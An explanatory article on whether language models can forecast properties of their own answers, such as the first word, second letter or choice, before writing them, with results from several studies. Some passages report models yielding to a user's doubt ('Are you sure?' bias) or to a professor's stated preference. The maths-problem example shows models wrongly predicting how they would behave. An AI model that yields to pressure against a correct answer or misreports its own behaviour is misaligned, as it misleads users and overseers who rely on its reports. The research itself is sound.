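# Which properties of its own future output a language model can forecast without generating it

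## What does it mean to forecast an answer without writing it?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. Self-prediction is the task of stating a property of an answer before generating any of it, such as its first word, its length, or the name of the hero in a story. Researchers have tested language models on this task since at least 2023 to learn what information the models have about their own behaviour. Advance notice of an answer would also help the people who run or supervise the models. The models forecast some features of their answers fairly well and others hardly at all.

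### How a model writes

Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-2, used in some of the experiments in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022), has 50,257. The model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every token position. It then uses the last layer's hidden state at the final position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, gives probabilities for the next token only.

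A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the draw follows the model's probabilities unchanged, while temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding. The lecture notes *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) reduce the procedure to a loop of three steps: start with a sequence, choose the next token, append it and repeat. The loop ends when the model selects a special token that marks the end of the answer. Because each appended token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, one chance draw early in a story can alter everything after it.

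In theory, greedy decoding (temperature 0) gives the same answer every time, but on commercial services the answer often varies. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab: servers process requests in batches, and the batch size varies with the load, which slightly changes the arithmetic. Special software removes the variation in answers, with an average slowdown of 34.35% according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

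### Properties, and the formula for the k-th token

Let x be the prompt and y the finished answer. A property is any function g(y), such as the answer's second letter, its number of tokens or the option it chooses in a multiple-choice question. Forecasting a property means giving its value, or the probability of each possible value, from x alone.

For the first token this is easy, since a single forward pass yields p(y₁ | x) exactly. The second token depends on which token came first, the third on the first two, and so on. The probability of a given token at position k is therefore a sum over every prefix, meaning every string of k−1 tokens with which the answer might begin:

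p(yₖ | x) = Σ p(prefix | x) · p(yₖ | x, prefix)

Boyd and colleagues worked out how much computation it takes to calculate such sums exactly. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the next token takes one call to the model, and the token K steps ahead takes on the order of V^(K−1) calls. For GPT-2, the third token involves about 2.5 billion two-token prefixes. In a Markov chain, where the next symbol depends only on the current one, the computation grows only as K·V², because all histories that end in the same symbol can share one calculation. A language model can't share calculations this way because its hidden state depends on the entire history. In practice, one can instead let the model write many answers and count the results. Boyd and colleagues found better sampling methods that cut the variance of the estimate about sixfold in a GPT-2 test. But all of these methods generate text, which a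 forecast is meant to avoid.

Under greedy decoding, only one prefix can occur, so the sum has a single term. The first pass fixes y₁, the second takes y₁ as input and fixes y₂, and after k passes the k-th token is known. This takes far less computation than summing over billions of prefixes, but the passes must run in series because each needs the result of the one before. The process is called computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut, meaning no way to find yₖ in far fewer serial steps.

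*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that, when asked to name an animal, answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. "Cat" and "bat" share the second letter "a", so a perfect forecaster gives "a" a probability of 60% + 10% = 70%, and "e" the remaining 30%. If the forecaster has to choose one letter, "a" is the best choice and will be right 70% of the time. A forecaster that instead predicts "a" in 70% of trials and "e" in 30% matches the frequencies perfectly but is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so accurate probabilities don't guarantee the highest possible hit rate.

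Whether a forecast is correct also depends on the decoding rule. Suppose the model answers "cat" 40% of the time, "bear" 30% and "penguin" 30%. The greedy answer is "cat", whose second letter is "a", but 60% of sampled answers have "e" as their second letter. Anyone scoring a forecast of the second letter therefore has to specify first whether it is about the greedy answer or a sampled one.

### The standard test

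Binder and colleagues test self-prediction in two separate conversations, so the model cannot see its actual answer when it makes the forecast. In one, the model receives an ordinary question, the object-level prompt, such as a request to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". It answers at temperature 0, perhaps with "Fuji". In the other, it receives a hypothetical question, which quotes the object-level prompt and asks what the second character of its response would be. If the answer was "Fuji", the correct forecast is "u".

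The model must reply without chain of thought, the reasoning that models can write out before a final answer. Otherwise it could draft the answer and read the property off the draft. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) impose the same rule in *Me, Myself, and π*. Their prompt asks for the k-th word of the coming answer, forbids step-by-step thinking and accepts only a single word. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) instead lets a model send a prompt to its own API and read the reply, which is a sensible way to find out what the model would answer but does not involve forecasting.

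Binder and colleagues ask a model about a property of its answer rather than the whole answer, because a model asked "What would your output be given this prompt?" could ignore the opening words and just answer the prompt. Their main list of properties covers the first three characters and the first three words of a response, whether it starts with a vowel, whether a number is even, whether a choice falls within a given set of options, and whether it fits a description such as "wealth-seeking".

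An earlier test had a different weakness. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) showed a model five possible continuations of a text, each one to six words long, and asked which would be its own. The other four came from three different models and the original document. Because the right answer was among the choices, a model could succeed by recognising its own style, which makes the task closer to recognition than to forecasting.

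Binder and colleagues count refusals as errors, which stops a model from raising its score by skipping hard cases. But before any special training, the models they tested refused about half of the hypothetical questions, for instance by replying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said. A low score for a model without that training therefore reflects both unwillingness to answer and inability to predict.

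### What an accuracy figure is worth

If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, anyone who always guesses "even" is right 80% of the time without reading the prompts. This is the most-common-answer baseline, and Binder and colleagues treat any forecast that does not beat it as a failure. An accuracy of 80% would show no forecasting ability here, whereas 50% on the second letter could be impressive if the most common letter appears in only a quarter of answers. For a numerical property such as length, *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) uses an analogous baseline that guesses the median length for every prompt.

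The noise floor limits how accurate a forecast can be. When a model samples, the same prompt yields different answers, and no predictor that reads only the prompt can tell which one will come. Merzouk and colleagues estimated this floor for length on one set of mathematics problems by drawing ten fresh answers to each prompt and measuring their spread. If the baseline accuracy for some property is 60% and the best attainable is 70%, a forecaster at 68% has achieved four fifths of the possible improvement, even though its score looks mediocre. Greedy decoding removes almost all of the noise, which makes scoring simpler, but the results then concern only one of the many answers the model might give.

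A model that beats the baseline may have used only information in the prompt. Anyone who reads a request for a haiku, for example, can predict a short answer. Earlier researchers had derived labels from a model's hidden states and treated the model's success at predicting those labels as a sign of introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained simple classifiers on the input alone, before any layer had processed it, and these matched or beat the model. A study of self-prediction therefore also needs an input-only baseline, and Merzouk and colleagues include one that uses the length and wording of the prompt.

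Binder and colleagues use a stricter comparison. They train a second model on the first model's behaviour and check whether it forecasts that behaviour as well as the first model does. Even if the first model forecasts itself better, that would not show that it inspects its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such an advantage to the model's access to its own learned abstractions, and says it does not demonstrate explicit awareness of how the model processes anything. Researchers can test whether a forecast is accurate without settling that dispute.

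### Asking the model and reading its hidden states

The tests above collect self-report forecasts, predictions that the model states in words. A probe forecast is made by a probe, a separate small network that reads the model's hidden states. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, run a prompt through a model and store the hidden states that will produce the first token. They then let the model write its greedy answer, record g(y), and train a neural network probe to predict that value from the stored states. On new prompts, the probe makes its prediction before the model has written anything. Merzouk and colleagues use only linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. A probe that simple can do little computing, so whatever it finds must already be present in the hidden state in a fairly plain form.

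Probe forecasts and self-report forecasts can disagree without either being faulty. The probe reads the hidden state that the object-level prompt produces. In a self-report test, the model instead processes a hypothetical question that quotes the prompt, and must work out what it would have done with the prompt alone. The probe has also been trained on many labelled examples, while a model without special training has usually seen few or none. Dong and colleagues found self-reports of length far less accurate than probes, and the difference in the number of examples may explain part of that gap. A probe's success shows that information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses the information when it writes or could put it into words.

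### Distance and composition

A property can be hard to forecast because it appears many tokens into the answer (distance) or because it takes a lot of work to compute, even from the finished text (composition). These difficulties can occur separately or together.

| | Little to compute from the text | Much to compute from the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in the answer** | The first word of the reply to "Is Paris in France?" | Whether the year in the reply to "When did the First World War end?" is divisible by seven |
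| **Late in the answer** | The last word of a bedtime story | The total price of a week's shopping, from a list the model is to draw up |

The reply about Paris is barely a forecast, because the model can begin to answer, stop after one word and be right. The year 1918 comes just as early, but to tell whether it is divisible by seven (it is), the model has to find the year and do the division inside its layers before it writes anything. Binder and colleagues speculate that self-prediction works by two such steps within a forward pass: earlier layers arrive at "Fuji", and later layers extract the "u". If they are right, both steps have to fit into a fixed number of layers, which is unlikely to be possible for an answer of several hundred words.

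A token late in the answer can still be easy to forecast. A formal letter ends with the sender's name whatever its middle paragraphs contain, so almost every prefix in the sum leads to the same last word. Forecasting gets harder when likely prefixes lead to different words. A coarse-grained property, one that ignores most detail of the answer, such as its approximate length, may stay predictable because most likely answers share it, even though it depends on every token.

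Naphade and colleagues define short-horizon and long-horizon self-prediction by distance alone. They describe the model as a policy π, which assigns probabilities to the next token given the text so far, s. For a fixed horizon of K tokens, the short-horizon quantity is the average of a property g over the continuations that the model might write:

f(π, s) = E[ g(s, next K tokens) ]

A model is introspective in their sense if it can compute this value directly and with high accuracy. In the animal example, where g is 1 if the second letter is "a" and 0 otherwise, the value is 0.7. The long-horizon quantity is the limit of the same average as K goes to infinity, though in practice K is a large finite number. It is meant for properties that emerge only over a long text, such as a gradual change of persona. Neither definition limits how much computation g may take, so divisibility by seven counts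 as a short-horizon property however hard the sum is.

Their k-th-word task nearly isolates the effect of distance, since the model only has to count to the right word and needs no further processing after that. The main text gives k as 1 to 10 and the appendix as 1 to 3, so the distance tested is unclear. Binder and colleagues' questions about letters add processing without adding distance. If a model forecasts its first word correctly but gets that word's second letter wrong, distance can't explain the error.

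## How well do models predict the first words and letters of their answers?

Laine and colleagues included an early version of this test, called Predict Tokens, in the Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), a benchmark of what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. Models had to predict which token they would produce in response to a given text. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.26. In another task, models had to predict which of two equally applicable decision rules they would follow. Every model did only slightly better than chance, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

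Binder and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score on Predict Tokens to 0.41 by training it to forecast its own answers. They also trained a control version on similar tasks that it could solve from worked examples in the prompt. That version stayed at 0.26, so practice with this kind of question does not explain the gain. Across the whole benchmark, self-prediction training made almost no difference (0.48 against 0.47).

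### Training a model on its own answers

Binder and colleagues had a model answer ordinary prompts at temperature 0 and recorded properties of each answer. For example, a model asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji" might answer "Togo", whose second letter is "o". They then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further, to predict these properties. In this example, the input asked what the second letter of the model's answer would be if it were given that prompt, and the target output was "o". The training pair did not include the word "Togo". Each model was trained once on each of about 30,000 such pairs.

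The training prompts came from six datasets: sentences from Wikipedia to complete, sequences of countries, sequences of colours, school science questions, and two sets of dilemmas about gaining wealth or power. Six other datasets were used only for testing: story sentences to complete, sequences of animals, sequences of English words, exam questions from many subjects, and dilemmas about short-term reward and about survival. The test therefore covered the same properties on new kinds of prompts. Binder and colleagues point out, for example, that a model trained to predict the second letter of its Wikipedia completions was then tested on the second letter of animal names.

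With training, average accuracy on the held-out datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Meta's Llama 70B, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for the older GPT-3.5. Before training, only GPT-4o narrowly beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer.

The rise from 32.6% to 49.4% can't be read purely as better prediction, because refusals counted as errors and GPT-4o may have become more willing to answer after training. If the untrained model refused exactly half of the questions, it was right on about 65% of those it answered, which is higher than its score after training. That figure isn't an estimate of its real ability, since its refusal rate may not have been one half and the questions it answered may have been easier.

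### Results for each property

The averages hide large differences between properties. The table gives Binder and colleagues' accuracies on the held-out datasets, in percent, before and after training.

| Property | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5 → 63.2 | 28.4 → 67.3 | 3.5 → 45.6 |
| Third word | 7.4 → 8.8 | 1.6 → 6.2 | 3.0 → 3.1 |
| Second letter | 19.0 → 49.8 | 19.1 → 47.6 | 16.0 → 32.3 |
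| Number is even or odd | 40.4 → 60.7 | 57.7 → 63.2 | 60.4 → 45.9 |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3 → 74.4 | 51.2 → 64.0 | 42.0 → 73.9 |
| Fits an ethical description | 78.0 → 86.8 | 60.4 → 72.7 | 38.7 → 62.1 |
| Choice is among given options | 77.5 → 92.3 | 84.6 → 89.3 | 71.1 → 86.6 |

The highest percentages are not the most impressive results, because some properties are easier to guess than others. The last four properties have only two possible values, so the most-common-answer baseline is at least 50% for each. GPT-3.5's 45.9% on even and odd numbers is below that baseline. Most English words start with a consonant, so always answering "no" to the vowel question would score well above 50%. GPT-4o's 49.8% on the second letter, which has many possible values, probably reflects more foresight than its 74.4% on vowels.

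The question about options is the closest to ordinary question answering. The model answers an exam question with a single letter from A to D, and for the hypothetical question it predicts whether that letter would have been, for instance, either B or D. A model that knows the answer to the exam question only has to check whether it is one of those two letters.

The third word defeated all three models. GPT-4o gained 1.4 percentage points from training, and its forecasts still did not beat the most-common-answer baseline. A separate breakdown, which also includes GPT-4, shows how accuracy after training falls with position:

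| Property | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 58.4 | 62.1 | 63.7 | 41.9 |
| Second letter | 49.3 | 57.6 | 47.7 | 32.4 |
| Third letter | 38.7 | 48.4 | 30.0 | 23.6 |
| First word | 61.6 | 41.6 | 67.3 | 45.6 |
| Second word | 15.1 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 11.3 |
| Third word | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

Forecast accuracy declines differently for successive letters than for successive words. The first three letters usually belong to the first word, and often to the first token, so a model that has worked out how its answer begins has already determined all three. GPT-4o's 20-point drop in accuracy between the first letter and the third must therefore come mostly from the added step of spelling. Models process tokens rather than individual letters, so they have to rely on what they have learned about how each token is spelled. Three of the four models forecast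 their first word more accurately than its first letter. If both scores cover the same prompts, those models sometimes forecast the right word but the wrong first letter.

GPT-4o's score drops much more steeply for words, from 61.6% on the first to 15.1% on the second. The obvious explanation is that the second word normally takes at least one more forward pass. The mix of answers also changes, because only the story sentences among the held-out datasets regularly call for more than one word. The first-word score probably includes many one-word answers, such as the next animal in a sequence, which the second-word and third-word scores can't include. Some of the drop may therefore occur because the opening of a story sentence is harder to predict than the name of an animal.

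The main result holds for newer models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) repeated the training on four open models with 30,000 examples of the same type. On held-out categories of prompt, training raised accuracy from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 62.2% to 71.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B and from 52.9% to 64.7% for Gemma-4-31B. Always guessing the most common answer would score between 38% and 43%, so the trained models score roughly halfway between that baseline and 100%.

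Two of these models clearly beat their baselines without any training, Gemma by 14 points and DeepSeek by 24, whereas GPT-4o barely beat its own in 2024. Blandfort and Pawar report a single accuracy for all properties together, so their results don't show whether the newer models predict the second and third words any better.

### Forecasting probabilities

Binder and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts give the right probability for each possible value when the model samples its answers at temperature 1. They used 1,000 prompts, with 20 samples for each. They grouped the possible values by how often they occurred in the model's real answers, then compared the average real frequency in each group with the average forecast probability. The mean absolute deviation is the average size of the gap between the two across groups, and it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

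Llama 70B's deviation in predicting the second letter of the next animal in a sequence fell from 23.0 percentage points before training to 8.7 afterwards. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, only reached 21.3.

This is surprising because the training data contained no probabilities, only targets taken from answers at temperature 0. In the earlier example of the model that names an animal, the training would show only "a" as the correct second letter. A model that had just learned to name the most likely letter could put almost all of its probability on "a". Llama's forecasts came much closer to the actual distribution of its answers, including the less common ones. Binder and colleagues infer that the model simulates its whole distribution of possible answers, and not just the most likely one. That would make the forecasts more useful, because they would also indicate how consistently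 the model would give the same answer.

The improvement varied by model and property. GPT-4o's deviation fell from 20.6 to 6.2 for the first word and from 45.6 to 6.9 for the ethical descriptions, but only from 18.3 to 12.5 for the second letter. Llama's deviation fell from 23.4 to 3.1 for the first word but stayed at about 25 for the ethical descriptions, even though its accuracy on that property had risen by 12 points. A model can therefore get better at predicting its most likely answer without getting better at estimating how likely that answer is.

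Binder and colleagues also report small deviations for the second and third most common letters, between 3.4 and 4.5 points in both models. These figures make the forecasts look somewhat better than they are, because the third most common letter can never have a probability above one third and usually has much less, which leaves little room for a large gap. For the most common letter, where a larger gap is possible, the deviation was 12.3 points in Llama and 22.1 in GPT-4o.

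### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues propose that a model predicts the second letter of a word it has not written by simulating itself. When the model receives the ordinary prompt "Near the summits of Mount", one forward pass makes "Fuji" the most probable next word. The hypothetical question quotes the same prompt and asks for the second letter of the word the model would write next. They hypothesize that the model's middle layers process the quoted text much as they would process it alone and arrive at an internal representation of "Fuji", and that later layers look up the spelling and pick out the "u", which is all the model writes. A model inclined to say "Everest" would write "v" by the same steps.

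The model has to finish the first step early enough to leave layers for the second. If "Fuji" emerged only in the last few layers, the model could still write the word when asked for it directly, but it would have no layers left to spell it.

The self-simulation hypothesis fits much of the pattern in the results. One forward pass computes one next token, so self-simulation should work for the first word and simple facts about it, but stop working soon after. That would also explain why the same models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the name of a story's main character. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the first word is so hard to predict. Predicting it requires no spelling, and a perfect simulation would be right nearly every time, yet GPT-4o was wrong in more than a third of cases. The words around the quoted prompt presumably disturb the simulation, and when two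 answers are almost equally likely, a slight disturbance is enough to change which one the model predicts.

Another experiment tested whether a model's forecasts change when its behaviour does. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 ordinary answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed many of GPT-4o's answers, but the new data contained no hypothetical questions. If GPT-4o had stored facts about its old behaviour, its forecasts should still have described that behaviour. If it produces forecasts through the same process that produces its answers, the forecasts should have changed along with the answers.

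On prompts where the answer had changed, GPT-4o's forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. For the first word, the figures were 43.6% and 22.5%. For the third letter they were much closer, at 24.9% and 18.3%. Llama 70B's forecasts of the first word also matched the new behaviour more often than the old (47.7% against 12.6%), but its forecasts on the question about options matched the old behaviour 69.6% of the time. This was worse than guessing, which would match the old behaviour 50% of the time because that property has only two values.

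*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar link between forecasts and behaviour. It trained models to predict, without chain of thought, how their answers would change if the prompt were different. The models' behaviour drifted during training while the training targets stayed fixed, and the predictions ended up fitting the new behaviour better than they fit the targets.

These results don't show what happens inside the model's layers. Binder and colleagues suggested that others could look for the mechanism in open models such as Llama 70B, whose hidden states anyone can inspect. One direct test would be to search the middle layers for a representation of "Fuji" while the model answers the hypothetical question, replace it with one of "Everest", and see whether the output changes from "u" to "v".

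Naphade and colleagues looked inside an open model, Qwen3-32B, while it forecast its choices in ethical dilemmas rather than its first words. Two other experiments in open models are less direct, because they examine only what the models write. Blandfort and Pawar asked their trained models for facts that no single forward pass contains, such as how often the model would abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. The training that raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on single prompts from 45.8% to 73.6% barely changed the correlation between these reports and the model's measured behaviour, which went from 0.18 to 0.19. Their hypothesis, which is close to self-simulation, is that the pass about to produce an answer already represents its start, so training only has to connect that information to the output. Training would not help with a long-run frequency, because no single pass represents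 it.

Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B to use an arbitrary label as the first or second word of its answers to 500 questions. They then asked the model to predict that word, which it had not been trained to do, and it tended to name the right label. The first-word result is weak evidence because a model that ignored the request to predict and began its usual answer would also produce the label. The second-word version avoids this problem, but the researchers allowed the model to output only the 50 labels, which made the task much easier.

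### The sceptical reading

Instead of learning to predict themselves, these models may have learned to skip the words "suppose you were asked" and read the rest as a plain question, such as "What is the second letter of the next country after Laos, Peru, Fiji?" This is an ordinary two-step problem, like finding the second letter of the capital of France. A model that answers it will match its own behaviour because it tends to continue the sequence the same way each time, and it doesn't need to represent itself to do so.

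The experimenters have answered this objection in public discussion. They accept that the words "if you were asked" may make no difference. They think it matters more that the model computes a property of an answer it never writes down, and that the answer is specific to the model. Nothing about the world makes Togo the next country after Fiji, so a correct forecast reflects information about this particular model. They also point out that untrained models did badly, which would be odd if the hypothetical question were only a rewording.

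That last point is the weakest part of the reply. Untrained models often refused, and they may also have become confused by trying to take the hypothetical literally. If so, the training taught them to ignore the hypothetical and answer the plain question. The point about Togo is stronger, but it doesn't refute the sceptic, who agrees that the model's habits determine the answer.

The dispute matters less for forecasting because, on either account, the model begins to compute its answer and then uses the result to make its forecast. The accounts would give different forecasts when the answer the model computes as correct differs from the one it would give, for instance because it tends to agree with the user. In that case, a model that only rereads the question would wrongly forecast the answer it computes as correct.

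Singh and colleagues accept self-simulation as a possible mechanism but deny that it amounts to introspection in a strong sense. Self-simulation gives the model access to information that an outsider lacks, but does not require it to represent its own states as states. They compare it to classifying a text as positive or negative, which a model does by using its hidden states. Nobody concludes from this that the model is examining those states.

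In the original experiment, trained models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Llama 70B forecast its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 31.8%. Later results conflict on how general this advantage is. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no advantage beyond what the similarity between models would predict, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found none in two smaller models. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour are more informative than other models' explanations of that behaviour.

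### The k-th word in untrained models

Naphade and colleagues tested ten models on the k-th-word task described earlier, without training them for it. The models answered open-ended requests, mostly for creative writing, at temperature 0. A forecast counted as correct only if it matched the actual word, apart from capitals and punctuation. Llama 3.3 70B did best with 60.4%, GPT-4o reached 55.8%, and Hermes 4 405B came last with 38.2%. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 42.6%, below both Gemini 2.5 Flash (56.0%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (47.8%).

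These figures look far better than the earlier ones for second and third words, but they are hard to interpret. Naphade and colleagues report one score per model, not broken down by k, and it is unclear whether k went up to 3 or up to 10. If the test used the first, second and third words equally often, GPT-4o would have needed about 34% on the second and third words to reach 55.8% overall, even if it got every first word right. In the experiment by Binder and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged about 12% on those words after training. If k ran evenly from 1 to 10, the untrained model would have needed an average of about 51% on the second to tenth words, again assuming it got every first word right.

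The most likely reason for the difference is the prompts. A request for a story often leads to a stock opening such as "Once upon a time", and anyone who expects that opening can predict its second, third and fourth words too. Binder and colleagues gave their models the beginning of a story and told them to continue it immediately, which makes a stock opening less likely.

Naphade and colleagues checked that different models give different answers to their prompts, but they compared whole answers, and two stories can share their first four words and differ in everything after that. They do not report a most-common-word baseline for each k, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from such formulaic openings. The steep fall in accuracy from the first word to the second in Binder and colleagues' experiment is still better evidence for the effect of distance, although part of that fall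 may come from the change of material.

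## Which predictions fail when a model is asked about its own answers?

Binder and colleagues left six properties out of their main experiment because most models could not predict them better than a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. They published the prompts as a challenge for later models, but gave accuracy figures for only one of the six. The table gives an example of each.

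| Property | Example | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Main character | A detective story of about 500 words | The character's full name |
| Length | A short paragraph on photosynthesis | 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20, or more than 20 |
| Sentiment | A film review of under 100 words | Positive or negative |
| Opinion bias | A multiple-choice maths question, with a remark from the user that a professor favours answer B | Whether the model would have answered differently without the remark |
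| "Are you sure?" bias | The same maths question, which the model has already answered | Whether it will change its answer if the user doubts it |
| Correctness | The same maths question | Whether its answer would be right |

Binder and colleagues suggest that predicting these properties requires a model to simulate too many tokens in one forward pass. The sentiment of a review, for example, may depend on the whole text, which takes one pass per token to write.

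### One-letter answers

This can explain at most three of the six failures. In the last three rows of the table, the model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, so there is no long text to simulate. For instance, to predict opinion bias, the model has to work out which letter it would have chosen without the professor and compare it with the letter it did choose, which is already in the conversation. That doesn't look much harder than predicting whether its choice would be B or D, which was one of the properties in the main experiment.

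Correctness is hard to predict for a different reason. Binder and colleagues point out that it depends on the truth, which the model cannot look up. Even after writing its answer, a model would still have to judge whether it was right. Other researchers have nonetheless trained models to predict correctness with some success.

The length of the answer may not be the main obstacle in the first three rows either. A detective story usually introduces its detective in the opening sentences, so the name comes after perhaps twenty tokens rather than several hundred. The verdict of a short review often shows in its first few words, especially since the prompt demands strong approval or strong disapproval. Nearly every paragraph on photosynthesis has more than 20 words, so always guessing "more than 20" is almost always right. If most of the length prompts were like this one, the models had very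 little room to beat the baseline. Probes can also recover information about length and characters from the hidden states before the answer begins, so the model may already have some of the information its forecasts lack.

Training removed both failures to predict bias. Binder and colleagues later trained models to predict the "Are you sure?" bias, on a test with a 50% baseline. Llama 70B predicted whether it would change its answer with 74.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's changes with 76.5% accuracy. Trained models also beat the baseline on opinion bias, and again a model had no advantage in predicting itself.

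The models made these forecasts without chain of thought, so one forward pass is enough to predict both biases fairly well. GPT-4o cannot run Llama's computation, so its score suggests the forecasts rely on something visible in the question, such as how difficult or obscure it is.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 newer models on a wider range of forecasts. In many of the tests, they add or replace a sentence in a prompt, collect the model's answers to both versions, and ask the model in a separate conversation whether the edit would change its answer. The prompts are school maths problems, short programming tasks, requests that may be harmful, and questions that invite stereotyped answers.

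To correct for easy guesses, Zeng and colleagues compute a skill score by subtracting a dummy predictor's score from the model's. The dummy uses the model's overall rate of each behavior and ignores the individual question. A skill score of 0 means the model's forecasts were no better than the dummy's, and a negative score means they were worse.

The benchmark has nine tasks. For numerical forecasts, the score is 1 minus the squared error.

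| Task | Form of the forecast | Lowest possible dummy score | Highest possible skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this edit flip your answer? | Yes or no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| How likely is this edit to flip your answer? | Number from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | Number from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| What confidence did you give for this answer earlier? | Number from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
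| How often will a given feature appear in your output? | Number from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Which of three edits is most likely to flip your answer? | A, B or C | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Which of three parts of the prompt affects your answer most? | A, B or C | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| What will your whole output be? | Text | 0 | 1 |
| Write an edit that would flip your answer | Text | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns follow from the scoring rules. For a numerical task, the dummy always guesses the average, so its expected loss is the variance of the true values. That variance is at most 0.25 for values between 0 and 1, so the dummy scores at least 0.75. The highest possible skill, averaged over the nine tasks, is about 0.54, but Zeng and colleagues compare their results with a ceiling of 1.

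The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged +0.147, a little over a quarter of that maximum. Some models probably could not have reached the maximum. To save money, the researchers treated a single answer per prompt as the truth in this comparison, and the reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI generated that answer at temperature 1, which adds random variation that no prediction could account for.

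The models' ranking did not follow their general ability. On the yes-or-no question about edits, several small and mid-sized models showed more skill than stronger ones. The wording of the questions had little effect. Rephrasing them for six leading models changed the average score over five tasks by at most 0.02.

Zeng and colleagues give results for each task for three open models.

| Skill before training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
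|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output | +0.174 | +0.489 | +0.341 |
| How often a feature appears | −0.116 | +0.050 | −0.103 |
| Whether an edit flips the answer | −0.107 | −0.068 | +0.082 |
| Average of all nine tasks | −0.007 | +0.108 | +0.080 |
| Average without the two text tasks | −0.104 | −0.013 | −0.027 |

The scores for whole outputs look best only because the dummy scores zero on that task, so Qwen's +0.489 is just the average similarity between the text it predicted and the text it wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a maths problem, the model is asked only what answer it would give, so it can score well by solving the problem. Binder and colleagues avoided this question for that reason.

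The edit-writing task also has a dummy score of zero. Without these two tasks, all three models do worse on average than a predictor that doesn't use the question. Part of the shortfall comes from formatting, since a reply that the scoring program cannot parse counts as the worst possible forecast.

### Two wrong forecasts

Zeng and colleagues describe in detail several cases they chose because the forecasts were wrong. These cases show how the models went wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

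In one school maths problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much, and the model has to give their combined weight. Alex weighs 4 × 125 − 2 = 498 pounds, so the answer is 623. The edit adds a remark in brackets that Alex's recorded weight in this dataset is 497 pounds.

With the remark in place, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 trials, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 3. The researchers then showed each model both versions and asked whether its final answer would differ. All three answered no, which was correct only for Opus 4.7, since it usually still answered 623.

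GPT-5.5 and Gemini mispredicted how they would treat the remark, not how they would do the arithmetic. When they solved the edited version, they identified a contradiction between the remark and the rest of the problem, and followed the remark. When they made their forecasts, they identified the same contradiction but wrote that they would ignore the remark. Showing them the two versions side by side may have caused the error, because the comparison makes the remark easy to recognise as a trap. A model given only the edited problem may treat the remark as a correction.

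In the other example, Opus 4.7 had to write a function that finds how deeply brackets are nested in a string, and then estimate the probability that its code would call any of a list of built-in Python functions. It estimated 0.92, but only 1 of its 5 sampled programs called one, using `max()` to track the greatest depth. The other four used an ordinary comparison. The forecast scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48.

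Five samples are enough to reject this estimate, because if the true rate were 0.92, the chance of seeing the feature at most once in five programs would be about 1 in 5,000. In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 had listed the ordinary comparison as an alternative but rated it less common because `max()` is the idiomatic choice. That may well be right about how most programmers write this function, but it was wrong about the model's own code.

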